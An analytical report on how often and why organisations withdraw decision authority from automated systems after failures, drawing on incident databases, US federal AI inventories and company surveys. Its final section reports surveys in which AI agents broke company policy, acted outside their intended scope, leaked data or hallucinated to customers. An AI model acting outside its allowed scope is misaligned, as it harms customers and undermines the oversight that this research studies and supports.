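# When organisations take decision authority back from automated systems after failures

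## What it means to take authority back from an automated system

An automated system makes or carries out decisions. It can be a rule-based program, a statistical model or an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing websites or editing files). Lenders use automated systems to turn down loan applications, welfare offices to stop payments, and police forces to pick out suspects. When a system fails, its owner can repair it and keep using it, or take away some of its power. The second response is a rollback, in which an organisation or regulator withdraws some or all decision authority from an automated system that already held it. Researchers have mostly studied rollbacks under other names, such as "abandonment" and "cancellation", and they disagree about which cases to include, so the terms need to be defined before any count means much.

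### Authority and advice

Decision authority is the power to decide or act without a person first approving the result. A program that stops payments on doubtful benefit claims has this authority, while one that uses the same calculations only to list those claims for an official to investigate does not.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to run online services, turns this difference into a scale. It grades each system by the strongest thing the system does without a new human decision. At the first level, a system scores data that people give it. At the second, it looks up information and makes recommendations. At the third, it chooses its own queries but changes nothing. At the fourth, it carries out an action that a person has explicitly approved. Only at the fifth does it detect a problem and act alone,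 within a set of reversible actions that people approved in advance. Of the 22 language-model systems graded, 14 gave advice, six investigated without being able to change anything, and two could alter the running service. Greater capability alone does not move a system up the scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, similarly argues that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

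The boundary is blurry on both sides. If an official can reverse a program's decisions later, that is a safeguard, but the program still has decision authority, because a claimant whose payment has stopped is already short of money by the time anyone looks at the file. Some people would say that such a system lacks real authority. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, puts fraud detectors in a middle category, "human-on-the-loop", provided that people can override them afterwards.

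Advice can also carry authority that nobody formally gave it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, a woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to its clients, who made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that, on those facts, producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

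British law draws a similar line. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Automated decision-making*, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". (Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the new rules to 5 February 2026.) The word "meaningful" matters for rollbacks because organisations often take authority back by requiring a person's approval, and an official who clears two hundred cases an hour approves them in name only. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents whose users only approve. An announcement that staff will now sign off each decision is therefore weak evidence that authority has moved. The staff's refusal rate would be better evidence, but organisations seldom publish it.

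### One fraud detector, four changes

A benefits agency might use a program that compares claims against tax and address records. When a claim differs enough from these records, the program stops the payment and sends the claimant a letter. No official sees the case first, so the program has decision authority.

Then it starts confusing people who share a name and a date of birth, and several hundred eligible claimants lose their money. The agency's engineers correct the matching rule over a weekend, and on Monday the program goes on stopping payments as before. This is a repair, a fix that leaves decision authority unchanged, and it is not a rollback. (Software engineers also say "rollback" for going back to an earlier version of a program, which is how Zhao and colleagues use the word. An engineer who reinstalled last month's detector would be making a repair too, because last month's detector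 also stopped payments by itself.)

The errors continue, and the agency switches the program off for six weeks while it investigates. This is a suspension, a rollback meant to be temporary. When the program comes back, it can only propose a stop, which an official has to approve. This is a narrowing, which leaves the system running with less authority, whether through a required approval or a limit on what it may do. A year later the agency scraps the program altogether, which is a termination.

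Three of the four changes are rollbacks, though a researcher could reasonably record them as one rollback in three stages. The move from the pause to the approval rule restores some of the program's usefulness, and it looks like a narrowing of authority only when compared with the original arrangement. The termination removes less authority than the pause did, since by then the program could not stop a payment alone, but it counts as a rollback because it makes the earlier withdrawal permanent. If the program had only ever printed lists for officials, scrapping it would not have been a rollback, because it would have had no authority to lose.

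Something close to this happened in Britain. In August 2025 HMRC, the UK tax authority, began a large-scale comparison of Child Benefit claims with government travel records to find parents who had left the country. *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments stopped without warning. HMRC opened new enquiries until October, then suspended this work to deal with the problems, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC also narrowed the system's authority by no longer cutting off payments before contacting parents. It must now give families flagged by the system a month to confirm that they still live in the UK, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families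 wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

### Where published studies draw the line

Existing research would exclude much of this. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as abandoned when an organisation stops developing or using it because of actual or potential harm. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) applies the same term to systems stopped for any reason, including money, but leaves out those that the owner only updated or later brought back. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) looked for government systems that agencies had "paused or cancelled", so its list can include suspensions.

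These studies are worst at capturing cases where an organisation narrows a system's powers but keeps using it. Johnson and colleagues treat new rules around a system's use as a kind of repair, and would probably classify the detector's approval rule that way. Chappidi and Singh excluded the hiring company HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. If organisations usually respond to failure by narrowing a system's powers, studies designed this way will miss most of their responses.

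All three studies are also too broad in another way, because they include systems that never went live. Of the 61 systems that Redden and colleagues found, 21 never had any authority to withdraw. Eighteen of these, mostly facial recognition, were pre-emptively banned or placed under moratoriums, and three never got past development. Agencies had put 31 of the 61 into use. Another nine had reached a pilot, and whether they had authority depends on whether the pilot involved real cases. In Chappidi and Singh's set, 77 of 91 systems had gone live.

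Studies also differ on whether a system counts as abandoned when it is dropped in one place but kept in another. Johnson and colleagues count a policing product bought by dozens of departments as abandoned if even one of them dropped it. Chappidi and Singh do not count Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running in Pittsburgh. Both conventions are defensible, but the resulting totals count different things.

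### Three rollback rates

A rollback rate depends on its denominator. It can be the share of recorded incidents that led to a rollback, of deployed systems that were rolled back, or of organisations that carried out at least one rollback.

Suppose that 100 agencies run ten automated systems each, 1,000 in all. Over three years, 26 of the agencies roll back a total of 30 systems. In the same period, a public database records 120 incidents, 12 of which led to a rollback. The other rollbacks followed failures that the press never reported. The rollback rate is 10% per incident, 3% per system and 26% per organisation. All three figures describe the same three years, and a journalist could report any of them as the rollback rate.

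The rate per organisation is high here mainly because each agency has many systems. If every system has the same independent chance p of a rollback, the chance of at least one rollback in an organisation with n systems is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 3%, that chance is 26% for ten systems and 78% for fifty, though each system is equally reliable. Company surveys, such as the one by the communications firm Sinch, tend to measure the rate per organisation, which will rise as companies deploy more AI agents even if nothing else changes.

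The rate per system has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't separate how often systems fail from how often owners act on failures. If every rollback follows a failure, the rate is the share of systems that fail multiplied by the share of failed systems that their owners roll back. A rate of 3% could mean that 6% of systems fail and owners roll back half of them, or that 60% fail and owners roll back one in twenty. In the public sector, the rate usually can't be calculated at all. Redden and colleagues' 61 cases can't be divided by a total number of systems because, as they point out, most governments keep no register of the systems they use.

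The rate per incident comes closest to measuring how organisations respond to failure, but it covers only recorded failures. One incident can also include many failures. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, counts thousands of wrong decisions as one event. Its summary describes HMRC's response as an intervention to correct the errors, so a researcher working from that wording would probably record a repair. Databases built on press reports may also overstate the rate, since publicity can push a system's owner to act. They may understate it when the owner acts months later and nobody updates the entry. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

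### Failure, trigger and stated reason

Zhao and colleagues take three terms from engineering. A fault is a condition that can produce wrong behaviour, such as the careless matching rule in the invented detector. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as the merged record of two claimants. A failure is the point at which the service departs from what it should deliver, such as the missed payment.

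None of these has to be what makes the agency act. The trigger is the event or pressure that directly brings about the rollback, such as a loss, a court ruling or a newspaper story, and it can come long after the failure. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment. Johnson and colleagues record that the department decided to halt the pilot two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Any fault in the tool had presumably existed for much longer. The trigger is not quite certain, though, because a US senator had contacted the department about racial bias as soon as the story came out.

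The British case is less clear. According to a written answer from the UK Parliament (2025), HMRC left out a check for continuing UK employment on about 23,500 enquiries in order to streamline the process. The failure is also clear, but the trigger could have been the widespread press reports that The Detail mentions, HMRC's own monitoring, or calls from claimants, of which HMRC handled more than 22,500 between August 2025 and February 2026. The National Audit Office found that HMRC began to improve the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, which is too short a period for the order of events to show which of these was the cause.

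The reason an organisation gives in public may be true, partly true or simply convenient. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation. When Stanford gave it up, as Chappidi and Singh recount, the spokesperson's public statement discussed only the cost of maintaining it. Cost may well have been a real reason, but a researcher would code the case as budgetary from the statement alone and as harm from the press coverage. Johnson and colleagues found relatively few public explanations in the cases they studied, and they suspect that unstated motives such as shareholder pressure or financial projections also played a part.

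Redden and colleagues coded several causes per case, so they did not have to choose one when several contributed. They counted 147 factors across 61 systems, an average of more than two each. The counts show which pressures tend to appear together, but not which ones an agency would have ignored if they had occurred alone.

Two questions remain. The first is how often organisations withdraw authority after an automated system fails. Answering it requires counting the failures after which the owner changed nothing, which are the least likely to leave a record. The second is what causes the withdrawal. Answering that requires more than a long list of rollbacks. It also requires the dates of the failure, the outside pressure and the decision, and a comparison with systems that failed just as badly but kept their authority.

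## Counts from incident databases and lists of cancelled systems

Researchers can use public databases of failures to count withdrawals of authority. One of the larger ones is the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Chappidi and Singh searched it in October 2025, when it held 2,109 entries, and found 91 (4.3%) in which an organisation had abandoned a system. That share depends heavily on how cases get into the database and which of them the search could find, so it is weak evidence that organisations rarely take authority back.

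### From 2,109 entries to 91

The AIAAIC database has a column for how the system's developer or user responded, such as by apologising, reviewing a policy, dismissing an employee or suspending the system. Chappidi and Singh searched this column for thirteen words, including "suspension", "scrapped", "withdrawal" and "halted". The search matched 143 entries, or 6.8% of the database. The lead researcher then read each entry and the outside coverage it linked to, and the pair excluded 52. Some involved no AI system, such as scams that falsely claimed to use AI. In others, the owner had only updated the system, or had stopped it and later brought it back.

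The remaining 91 cases date from 2016 to 2025. Owners abandoned 77 of them after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. The 77 cases, 3.7% of the database, are the closest thing here to a count of rollbacks.

The 4.3% excludes reinstated systems, so it is close to a count of terminations. Malta's government stopped its "Safe City" video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it, so that case doesn't count. HMRC suspended its child benefit checks and then narrowed them, so they wouldn't count either. Chappidi and Singh say that "many" of the cases they reviewed were excluded for this reason, and they call the resurrection of abandoned systems a likely outcome. But they don't say how many of the 52 were resurrections and how many had nothing to do with AI, so including temporary rollbacks would give a figure between 4.3% and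 6.8%.

The true rate could be higher than even 6.8%, because the search covered only what contributors wrote in one column. If a contributor wrote that a company had "restricted" its chatbot or "added human review", none of the thirteen words would match. The search would therefore miss most narrowings before anyone decided whether to exclude them.

The denominator is probably too large. Chappidi and Singh removed irrelevant cases from the 143 matches but not from the other 1,966 entries, because they were studying why organisations abandon systems, not estimating a rate. Those entries presumably include more scams, arguments about datasets and systems that never went live. If only half of the 2,109 entries concerned a live system that somebody could have switched off, the 77 deployed cases would be 7.3% of them. The half is a guess, but removing irrelevant entries from the denominator can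 only raise the percentage.

### What the reasons measure

Chappidi and Singh sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories, and a case could fall into more than one. Their text and their summary table give different numbers for four of the six. The last column shows results from a separate survey of practitioners.

| Reason | AIAAIC, in the text (91 cases) | AIAAIC, in the table (91 cases) | Survey (17 projects) |
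|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 9 |

Both AIAAIC columns add up to 200. The table has seven more cases than the text under organisational dynamics and seven fewer in total across three other rows. My best guess is that some cases were recoded late and only the table or the text was updated.

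 The order of the four largest categories is the same either way.

Ethical concerns arose in 81 cases, or 89% of the abandoned systems. Of these, 41 involved bias or discrimination, and 41 involved privacy or security. These counts are weak evidence that ethics drives abandonment, because AIAAIC collects controversies. Nearly every entry includes an ethical complaint, probably even those in which the owner changed nothing. If the systems that kept running attracted complaints at the same rate, the complaints wouldn't explain why some owners stopped and others didn't. Chappidi and Singh themselves describe the result as unsurprising, given what the repository collects.

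Their survey gives a very different ranking. They recruited through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, received 36 complete responses and kept the 28 from people who had worked on AI systems. These practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped, and 23 that they considered justified. The survey column in the table combines the 12 and the five. In an appendix that lists the 12 abandoned projects separately, all of them have at least one development problem, such as poor performance or data that was hard to collect, and only three have an ethical concern.

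Part of the difference is timing. Of the 12 abandoned projects, only one had reached deployment, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance. A project that ends before launch has usually harmed nobody and attracted no protest. The difference also depends on who is reporting. Contributors to AIAAIC work from news stories and don't see the budgets and test results that practitioners do. The respondent who described the chatbot listed misinformation and overreliance, but also changed priorities, low uptake in a pilot and a slow timeline. A press report on the same closure could easily have mentioned only the first two. The survey includes only one deployed system, which is too few to separate the effect of timing from the effect of who is reporting.

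Incident databases mostly lack cases like the five continued projects, in which a known problem did not lead to withdrawal. In one of them, a respondent warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent some, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". The counts of 12 abandoned and five continued projects do not give a reliable rate of abandonment, because the respondents were volunteers who chose which projects to describe.

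### Sixty-one government systems

Redden and colleagues compiled their earlier list of government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled between February and September 2020. They asked researchers and civil society organisations for examples and searched media reports, government documents and websites for more. Of the 61 systems they found, 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe including the UK, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Policing and law accounted for 32, and welfare and benefits for 12, including Australia's Robodebt scheme.

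The list includes 31 systems that agencies had put into use and 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoriums. Redden and colleagues warn that police forces in the places with bans or moratoriums could already have tried facial recognition through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI, so some of these cases may have been real withdrawals.

They recorded every factor that contributed to each decision:

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
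|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

Here effectiveness ranks first and fairness well down the list, almost the reverse of the AIAAIC results. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies coded cases. Redden and colleagues count only the government's own concerns under privacy and fairness, so an outside group's complaint about bias would go under civil society criticism. Chappidi and Singh count an ethical concern regardless of who raised it. The same cancelled policing tool could therefore count as an ethical case in their study and as a case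 of poor effectiveness and civil society criticism in Redden and colleagues' study.

"Legal action" also covers more than lawsuits. Nine of the 19 cases involved city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing, so treating all 19 as lawsuits would greatly overstate the role of the courts.

For the 31 systems already in use, media coverage played a part in 17 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. Redden and colleagues conclude that such a cancellation "usually follows critical media coverage, legal interventions and review". The totals allow a fairly wide range of readings. Since 17 and 18 add up to 35, at least four systems must have had both kinds of pressure. At the other extreme, all 17 media cases could be among the 18, which would leave 13 systems with neither. So somewhere between 58% and 100% of these cancellations involved outside scrutiny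 of one kind or the other. The lower part of that range seems more likely to me than the upper part,

 because Redden and colleagues found critical media coverage in almost every case with a critical government review.

The search method also favours cancellations that the press covered. Because the team searched media reports, a system that an agency quietly switched off would make the list only if one of the experts happened to know about it. In one quieter case, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and used the findings in deciding not to go ahead. The list can't be used to estimate how common such decisions are.

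The two studies show that organisations publicly abandoned at least 77 deployed systems between 2016 and 2025, and that governments had stopped using at least 31 systems by late 2020. The figures can't be added together because some systems may be on both lists.

### The US federal inventory

Calculating a rate per system requires a list that includes systems with no incident or cancellation. The US government has a list that comes close. Each year, civilian agencies report their uses of AI, including retired ones, to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the 2025 inventory contains about 3,600 uses, and agencies had retired roughly 9% of them.

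That 9% is a poor measure of withdrawal because it includes projects that never went live, and because new entries lower the percentage. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 in one year, mainly because it began to include research and development. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

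A better method is to follow the same AI uses from one year to the next, as Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) did in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. The published files had no common identifier, so they first matched entries by title. They then scored the remaining pairs on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices, and checked the 186 most promising pairs by hand, accepting 170. In total, they found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

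| Stage in 2024 | Uses | Deployed in 2025 | Retired in 2025 | Share retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 75 | 128 | 23.6% |
| Pilot | 171 | 51 | 29 | 17.0% |
| Deployed | 584 | 450 | 80 | 13.7% |

About one in seven deployed uses had ended within a year. Agencies also moved 21 deployed uses (3.6%) back to a pilot or to pre-deployment. These could be suspensions, or agencies may have read the categories differently, since OMB had changed the options. Another 33 deployed uses had no clear stage in 2025. Three of the 26 uses already retired in 2024 were back in 2025, two of them fully deployed, but 26 is a very small base for estimating how often retired uses return.

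Of the 237 uses that agencies newly retired, 157 had never got beyond a pilot. This is much closer to Chappidi and Singh's survey than to AIAAIC, where 85% of abandonments came after deployment. Most projects that end seem to end early, when the press has little to report.

### Retired, but for what reason?

The inventory does not record why a use ended. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one from the previous year's inventory whose "development and/or use has since been discontinued". It lists every field that agencies may have to fill in, and none is for the reason a use ended. OMB asked for the retirement date in 2024 but dropped that question in 2025. A use could have been retired because of a harmful error, an expired contract or a lack of users, and without a date researchers can't check whether the retirement followed a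 known failure.

Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) marked 72 of the 367 entries in its AI inventory as retired. That number is equal to almost a third of its 2024 list. The VA told Air Force Times that it discontinues any use that it can't bring into compliance, so some of the 72 may have ended for regulatory reasons, but the inventory doesn't show which ones.

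Agencies can also avoid having to stop a system by reclassifying it. They had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses or stop using them. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. Das and colleagues report that the VA completed its risk-management answers for most uses and moved the others to categories where those answers were no longer required. A change of category may reflect a change in how staff use a system, but it can also leave the system's authority unchanged.

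The inventory also cannot isolate systems that had decision authority. In 2024, agencies had to state whether their riskier uses could act without direct human involvement in ways that significantly affected rights or safety. More than 60% of the answers were "no", and OMB removed the question the following year. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) retired four uses, including Hurricane Score, which it had described as "one of many factors" in managing individuals' cases. If that description is accurate, the retirement removed only a source of advice, although the SCHUFA case showed that a score can settle a decision that officially belongs to someone else. Cases where an agency reduced a system's authority are even harder to find, because a system that loses the power to act alone is still listed as "deployed".

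The 13.7% is also uncertain because Das and colleagues could not match 801 of the 2,133 entries from 2024. Agencies may have renamed some of these systems and kept using them, which would make the true share of retirements lower, or deleted the entries for systems they had ended, which would make it higher. FedScoop reports that DHS's mid-2026 update removed some entries as well as retiring others. Das and colleagues also cite research on two German platforms that keep no earlier versions of their entries, so readers there have no old list to compare with the new one.

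### How far off the 4.3% could be

The 13.7% covers American agencies' retirements of AI systems for any reason over one year, while the 4.3% covers abandonments at any time that were recorded in a database of controversies. The two figures therefore don't show that an American agency is three times as likely to retire an AI system in an ordinary year as an organisation is to abandon one after a public failure.

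The federal figure is more useful as a baseline. If agencies retire 13.7% of deployed uses every year, they retire about 26% over two years (1 − 0.863²), whether or not anything goes wrong. If a researcher followed failed systems for two years and found that owners had ended a quarter of them, that would not yet be evidence that the failures made any difference. The baseline may be quite different in companies, and even in government it is based on only one pair of years.

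Uneven reporting is probably the largest source of error in the 4.3% figure. Suppose a failure is k times as likely to enter the database if a withdrawal follows it. The odds of withdrawal in the database (cases with a withdrawal divided by cases without one) are then k times the true odds. The observed odds are 91 to 2,018, or 0.045. If k is 5, because a cancelled system makes a better story, the true rate is about 0.9%. If k is one fifth, because owners who act quickly tend to avoid publicity, it is about 18%. Nothing in the database indicates which is closer. Missing updates add to the uncertainty, since if AIAAC's contributors recorded only one in three withdrawals, the actual rate among its entries would be 13%.

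AIAAIC could supply a comparison group that both lists lack for studying causes, namely systems that failed but kept running. A researcher could take a random sample of its entries with no recorded withdrawal, check what eventually happened to each system, and code those still running for the same six reasons. Legal concerns would be the most interesting of the six because they appear in about 40% of the abandoned cases, whereas ethical complaints arise in almost every controversy. If legal concerns were much rarer among the systems that kept running, that would be evidence that legal pressure leads owners to abandon systems.

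## Surveys of companies that deployed AI agents

Many failures inside companies never reach a public database, so several firms have surveyed managers about them. The most detailed figures on withdrawn agents come from Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and voice services to businesses. It surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries in early 2026 and reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a live AI agent that communicates with customers (Sinch, 2026).

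The 74% figure is far above the 4.3% of AIAAIC entries that ended in abandonment, but the two are compatible. The 74% is the share of organisations that withdrew at least one agent, so withdrawing one agent out of fifty counts the same as withdrawing all of them.

### What Sinch asked

The respondents were directors, vice-presidents and top executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), they came from an independent panel, and the sample excluded organisations that neither used nor planned to use AI in customer communications.

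Sinch asked whether a deployed AI agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The middle column below shows the answers reported in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026). The last column shows each reason's share of the "yes" total.

| Answer | Share of answers | Share of reported rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, due to leakage of personal or other data | 31% | 42% |
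| Yes, due to hallucination or brand risk | 22% | 30% |
| Yes, due to lack of auditability | 16% | 22% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 4% | 5% |
| No | 24% | – |
| Don't know | 2% | – |

The "yes" answers add up to 73% here, presumably because of rounding. In another version of the page, Sinch gives 5.9% for other reasons and 22.8% for "no", which brings the "yes" total to 74%.

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, in this case to a customer. Lack of auditability means that the company could not reconstruct what its agent had done. A company could withdraw an agent because it could not be audited, before it had harmed anyone, so a "yes" does not always mean that customers noticed a failure.

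The rate ranged from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services, with financial services at 69% and healthcare at 75%. Across regions, it ranged from 63% in North America to 83% in Asia-Pacific.

The wording probably pushed the total up. Some respondents may have taken "rolled back" to mean restoring an earlier version of the software, which is only a repair. Respondents could also choose from four answers that meant yes but only one that meant no. However, the question excludes agents that a company dropped because they cost too much or nobody used them.

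### Three-quarters of which companies?

Only 62% of respondents said their organisation had an agent live. The press release describes the 74% that had rolled back an agent as a share of enterprises, and the trade publication CX Dive repeated it that way. Sinch's full report describes it as a share of "those that have already shipped", and CXM's *Are Enterprises Deploying AI Agents Faster Than Their Governance Can Handle?* also applies it to the 62%. If the 74% applies to the whole sample, about 1,870 of the 2,527 organisations had rolled back an agent. If it applies only to those with a live agent, the number is about 1,160, or 46% of the sample.

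The second reading fits the numbers better. If everyone answered the question, only 26% of respondents said "no" or "don't know", although 38% had no live agent. At least 12% must then have launched an agent, withdrawn it and had none running when Sinch surveyed them. The word "ever" in the question allows for this. But the Latin American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* reports that 49% of Mexican organisations had a live agent and 85% had rolled one back, so at least 36% would have had to withdraw an agent and have none running. That is hard to believe, because Sinch otherwise classifies these companies as still planning to deploy.

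The regional results don't settle the matter, because the four regions average about 73% whether each region is weighted by all its respondents or only by those with live agents, and Sinch does not publish how many people answered the question.

If only companies with a live agent answered the survey, the 74% would exclude any company that had stopped using agents altogether, such as one that shut down its only agent in 2025 and never replaced it. In that case, the survey could not show how many companies give up on agents after a failure.

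### A high rate per company and a low rate per agent

The earlier formula for the rate per organisation, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to companies with n agents each. If each agent has an independent chance p of being rolled back, setting the rate to 74% gives p = 1 − 0.26^(1/n).

| Agents per company | Chance of rollback per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3.3 | 34% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 26 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.7% |

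If companies ran enough agents each, three-quarters of them could have rolled one back even if 95% of agents never had a problem serious enough to cause a rollback. Sinch does not report the number of agents per company. Its *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) gives the nearest substitute, an average of 3.3 channels per deployment, such as web chat, email and WhatsApp. One agent per channel would imply a rollback rate of 34% per agent. But one agent can serve several channels, and a large company can run several agents on the same channel.

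The formula also tends to make agents look more reliable than they are. A company's agents often share a model, a supplier and a customer database, so one fault can affect all of them. If they always failed together, the rate per agent would be 74% however many agents there were.

The estimate also depends on how evenly agents are spread across companies. If half the companies had two agents and half had 50, the average would still be 26. With a 5% chance of rollback per agent, about 10% of the small users and 92% of the large ones would see at least one rollback, or 51% overall. Reaching 74% would require a chance of about 28% per agent. The 5% figure is therefore an optimistic estimate for an average of 26 agents.

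The question includes the word "ever", so p covers an agent's whole life so far and n includes agents the company has already retired. Neither can be compared directly with the 13.7% of deployed uses that US federal agencies retired in a single year.

### Why companies with mature guardrails reported more rollbacks

Among organisations that described their guardrails (the rules and technical limits on what an agent may do) as fully mature, the rollback rate was 81%. In the same press release, Daniel Morris, Sinch's product chief, concluded from this that governance is not enough, because otherwise "the most mature teams would roll back less, not more". He also concluded that these teams are "seeing failures sooner" because they have better monitoring.

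Both could be true, and the survey can't show how much each contributes. Suppose 90% of companies with weaker guardrails have a serious failure, and 80% of those notice it and withdraw the agent, giving a rollback rate of 72%. If mature guardrails cut failures to 85% but raise noticing to 95%, the rollback rate rises to about 81%, even though the guardrails prevented some failures. The rates would also be 72% and 81% if the guardrails prevented no failures, both groups noticed 90% of their failures, and failures occurred at 80% of companies with weaker guardrails and 90% of those with mature ones.

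Sinch does not apply the monitoring explanation consistently. In its European edition, it attributes a below-average rate of data leaks to privacy rules that "appear to prevent incidents, not just delay them". In its North American edition, it describes North America, the region with the lowest rollback rate, as deploying "with the most success". If a low rate among companies with weak guardrails suggests that they miss failures, a low rate in North America could suggest the same.

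The number of agents could account for the whole difference. Under the formula above, going from 74% to 81% takes only 23% more agents per company, for example 32 instead of 26, if each agent is as reliable as before. Sinch found that in financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the likelihood that an organisation was at the most advanced level of deployment. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026) also says that more agents and channels add to the work of keeping them safe.

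The responses also don't show whether a company built its guardrails before or after a rollback. Respondents rated their guardrails as they stood in 2026 but reported rollbacks from any time. A company that rolled back an agent in 2024 because it leaked customer data, then spent a year building controls, would count as a mature company with a rollback.

The ratings are also questionable. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 36% of top healthcare executives reported fully mature guardrails, compared with 18% of directors and managers in the same industry.

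Researchers could test this better by planting the same fault in agents at many companies, for instance by adding fake customer records that no agent should reveal. The share of agents that leaked the records would measure prevention, and the share of leaks that each company noticed would measure monitoring. If monitoring explains the 81%, companies with mature guardrails should leak no more often than others but notice far more of their leaks. If their guardrails don't prevent failures, they should leak about as often as others. Researchers would also need to know how many agents each company had and when it introduced guardrails and rolled agents back. Without such data, the seven-point gap is weak evidence for any view of governance.

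### Sinch's interest and its respondents' memories

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes in its report that satisfaction with that infrastructure is the best predictor of success with AI agents. Carey (2026) remarks in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* that this conclusion "conveniently aligns" with what the company sells.

Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) offers thin evidence for its claim about infrastructure. It relies largely on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, which may only mean that satisfied customers feel more prepared. Confidence made almost no difference to rollbacks, which 75% of the confident respondents reported, against 74% overall. The overall rollback figure may still be right, and Sinch states that it took no part in recruiting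 respondents, but it had a commercial reason to publicise a high number.

The answers depend on what each respondent knew and remembered. Among technical leaders, 78% reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. Sinch infers that business leaders often don't hear about rollbacks at their own company. This is plausible, although its published method doesn't mention comparing leaders from the same company. Only 2% of respondents chose "don't know", which is surprisingly few for a question about whether a company with thousands of employees had ever rolled back any agent. Some of those who said "no" were probably guessing.

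The survey also had no follow-up, and Sinch has published nothing on how long the agents stayed off, whether they came back, or whether they came back with less authority. Sinch's blog post *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) says the extra work for human staff ends "when the agent comes back online", so the company seems to expect that many will. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told CX Dive that the high rate was almost a positive sign, because it showed that companies wanted to get their agents right. If Carlucci is right, many of these cases are suspensions or repairs, and the rate of termination is much lower than 74%.

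### Agents that misbehaved

Other surveys cover bad behaviour by agents but not what the company did next. The Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, an AI software company. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 53% of those in the UK had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. If the sample was split evenly between countries, it included about 86 people in the UK, and the UK figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which would still leave it well above the average.

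*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, by Mascellino (2026), covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for the security company Cequence. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations, and 29% reported a measurable effect.

In these two surveys, about three in ten companies had had an agent cause real trouble, yet more than twice that share of Sinch's respondents reported withdrawing one. Sinch's sample differs in that the companies are all large and their agents deal with customers. Some may also have acted before any harm occurred, as 35.6% of the organisations in the Cequence survey had caught a near miss. But the gap also strengthens the suspicion that Sinch's "rolled back" figure includes many ordinary software fixes.

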